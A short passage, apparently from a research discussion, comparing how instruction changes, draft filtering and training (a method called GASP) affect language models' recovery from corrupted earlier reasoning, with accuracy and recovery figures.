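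The filtering experiment also helps separate the effect of the instructions from that of the draft, because the final call used the same instructions whether the draft was unedited or filtered. Models reached their clean-slate accuracy in one of the 48 combinations with unedited drafts and in 19 with filtered drafts. The wording of the final instructions therefore can't explain the difference, though the extra calls may account for some of it.

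Yet changing the instructions can work better than retraining, as removing the request to check did for GPT-OSS-20B. The same change made the Qwen3 and Nemotron models worse on science questions, so an instruction's effect depends heavily on how the model was trained to respond to it.

In GASP, the agent's prompt never mentioned errors or asked for a check, and it stayed the same before and after training. The rise in recovery from 14.7% to 98.7% therefore didn't come from a change in the prompt. Li and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include an untrained model warned that its earlier reasoning may be corrupt, so it's unclear how much of that rise a good instruction could have produced.
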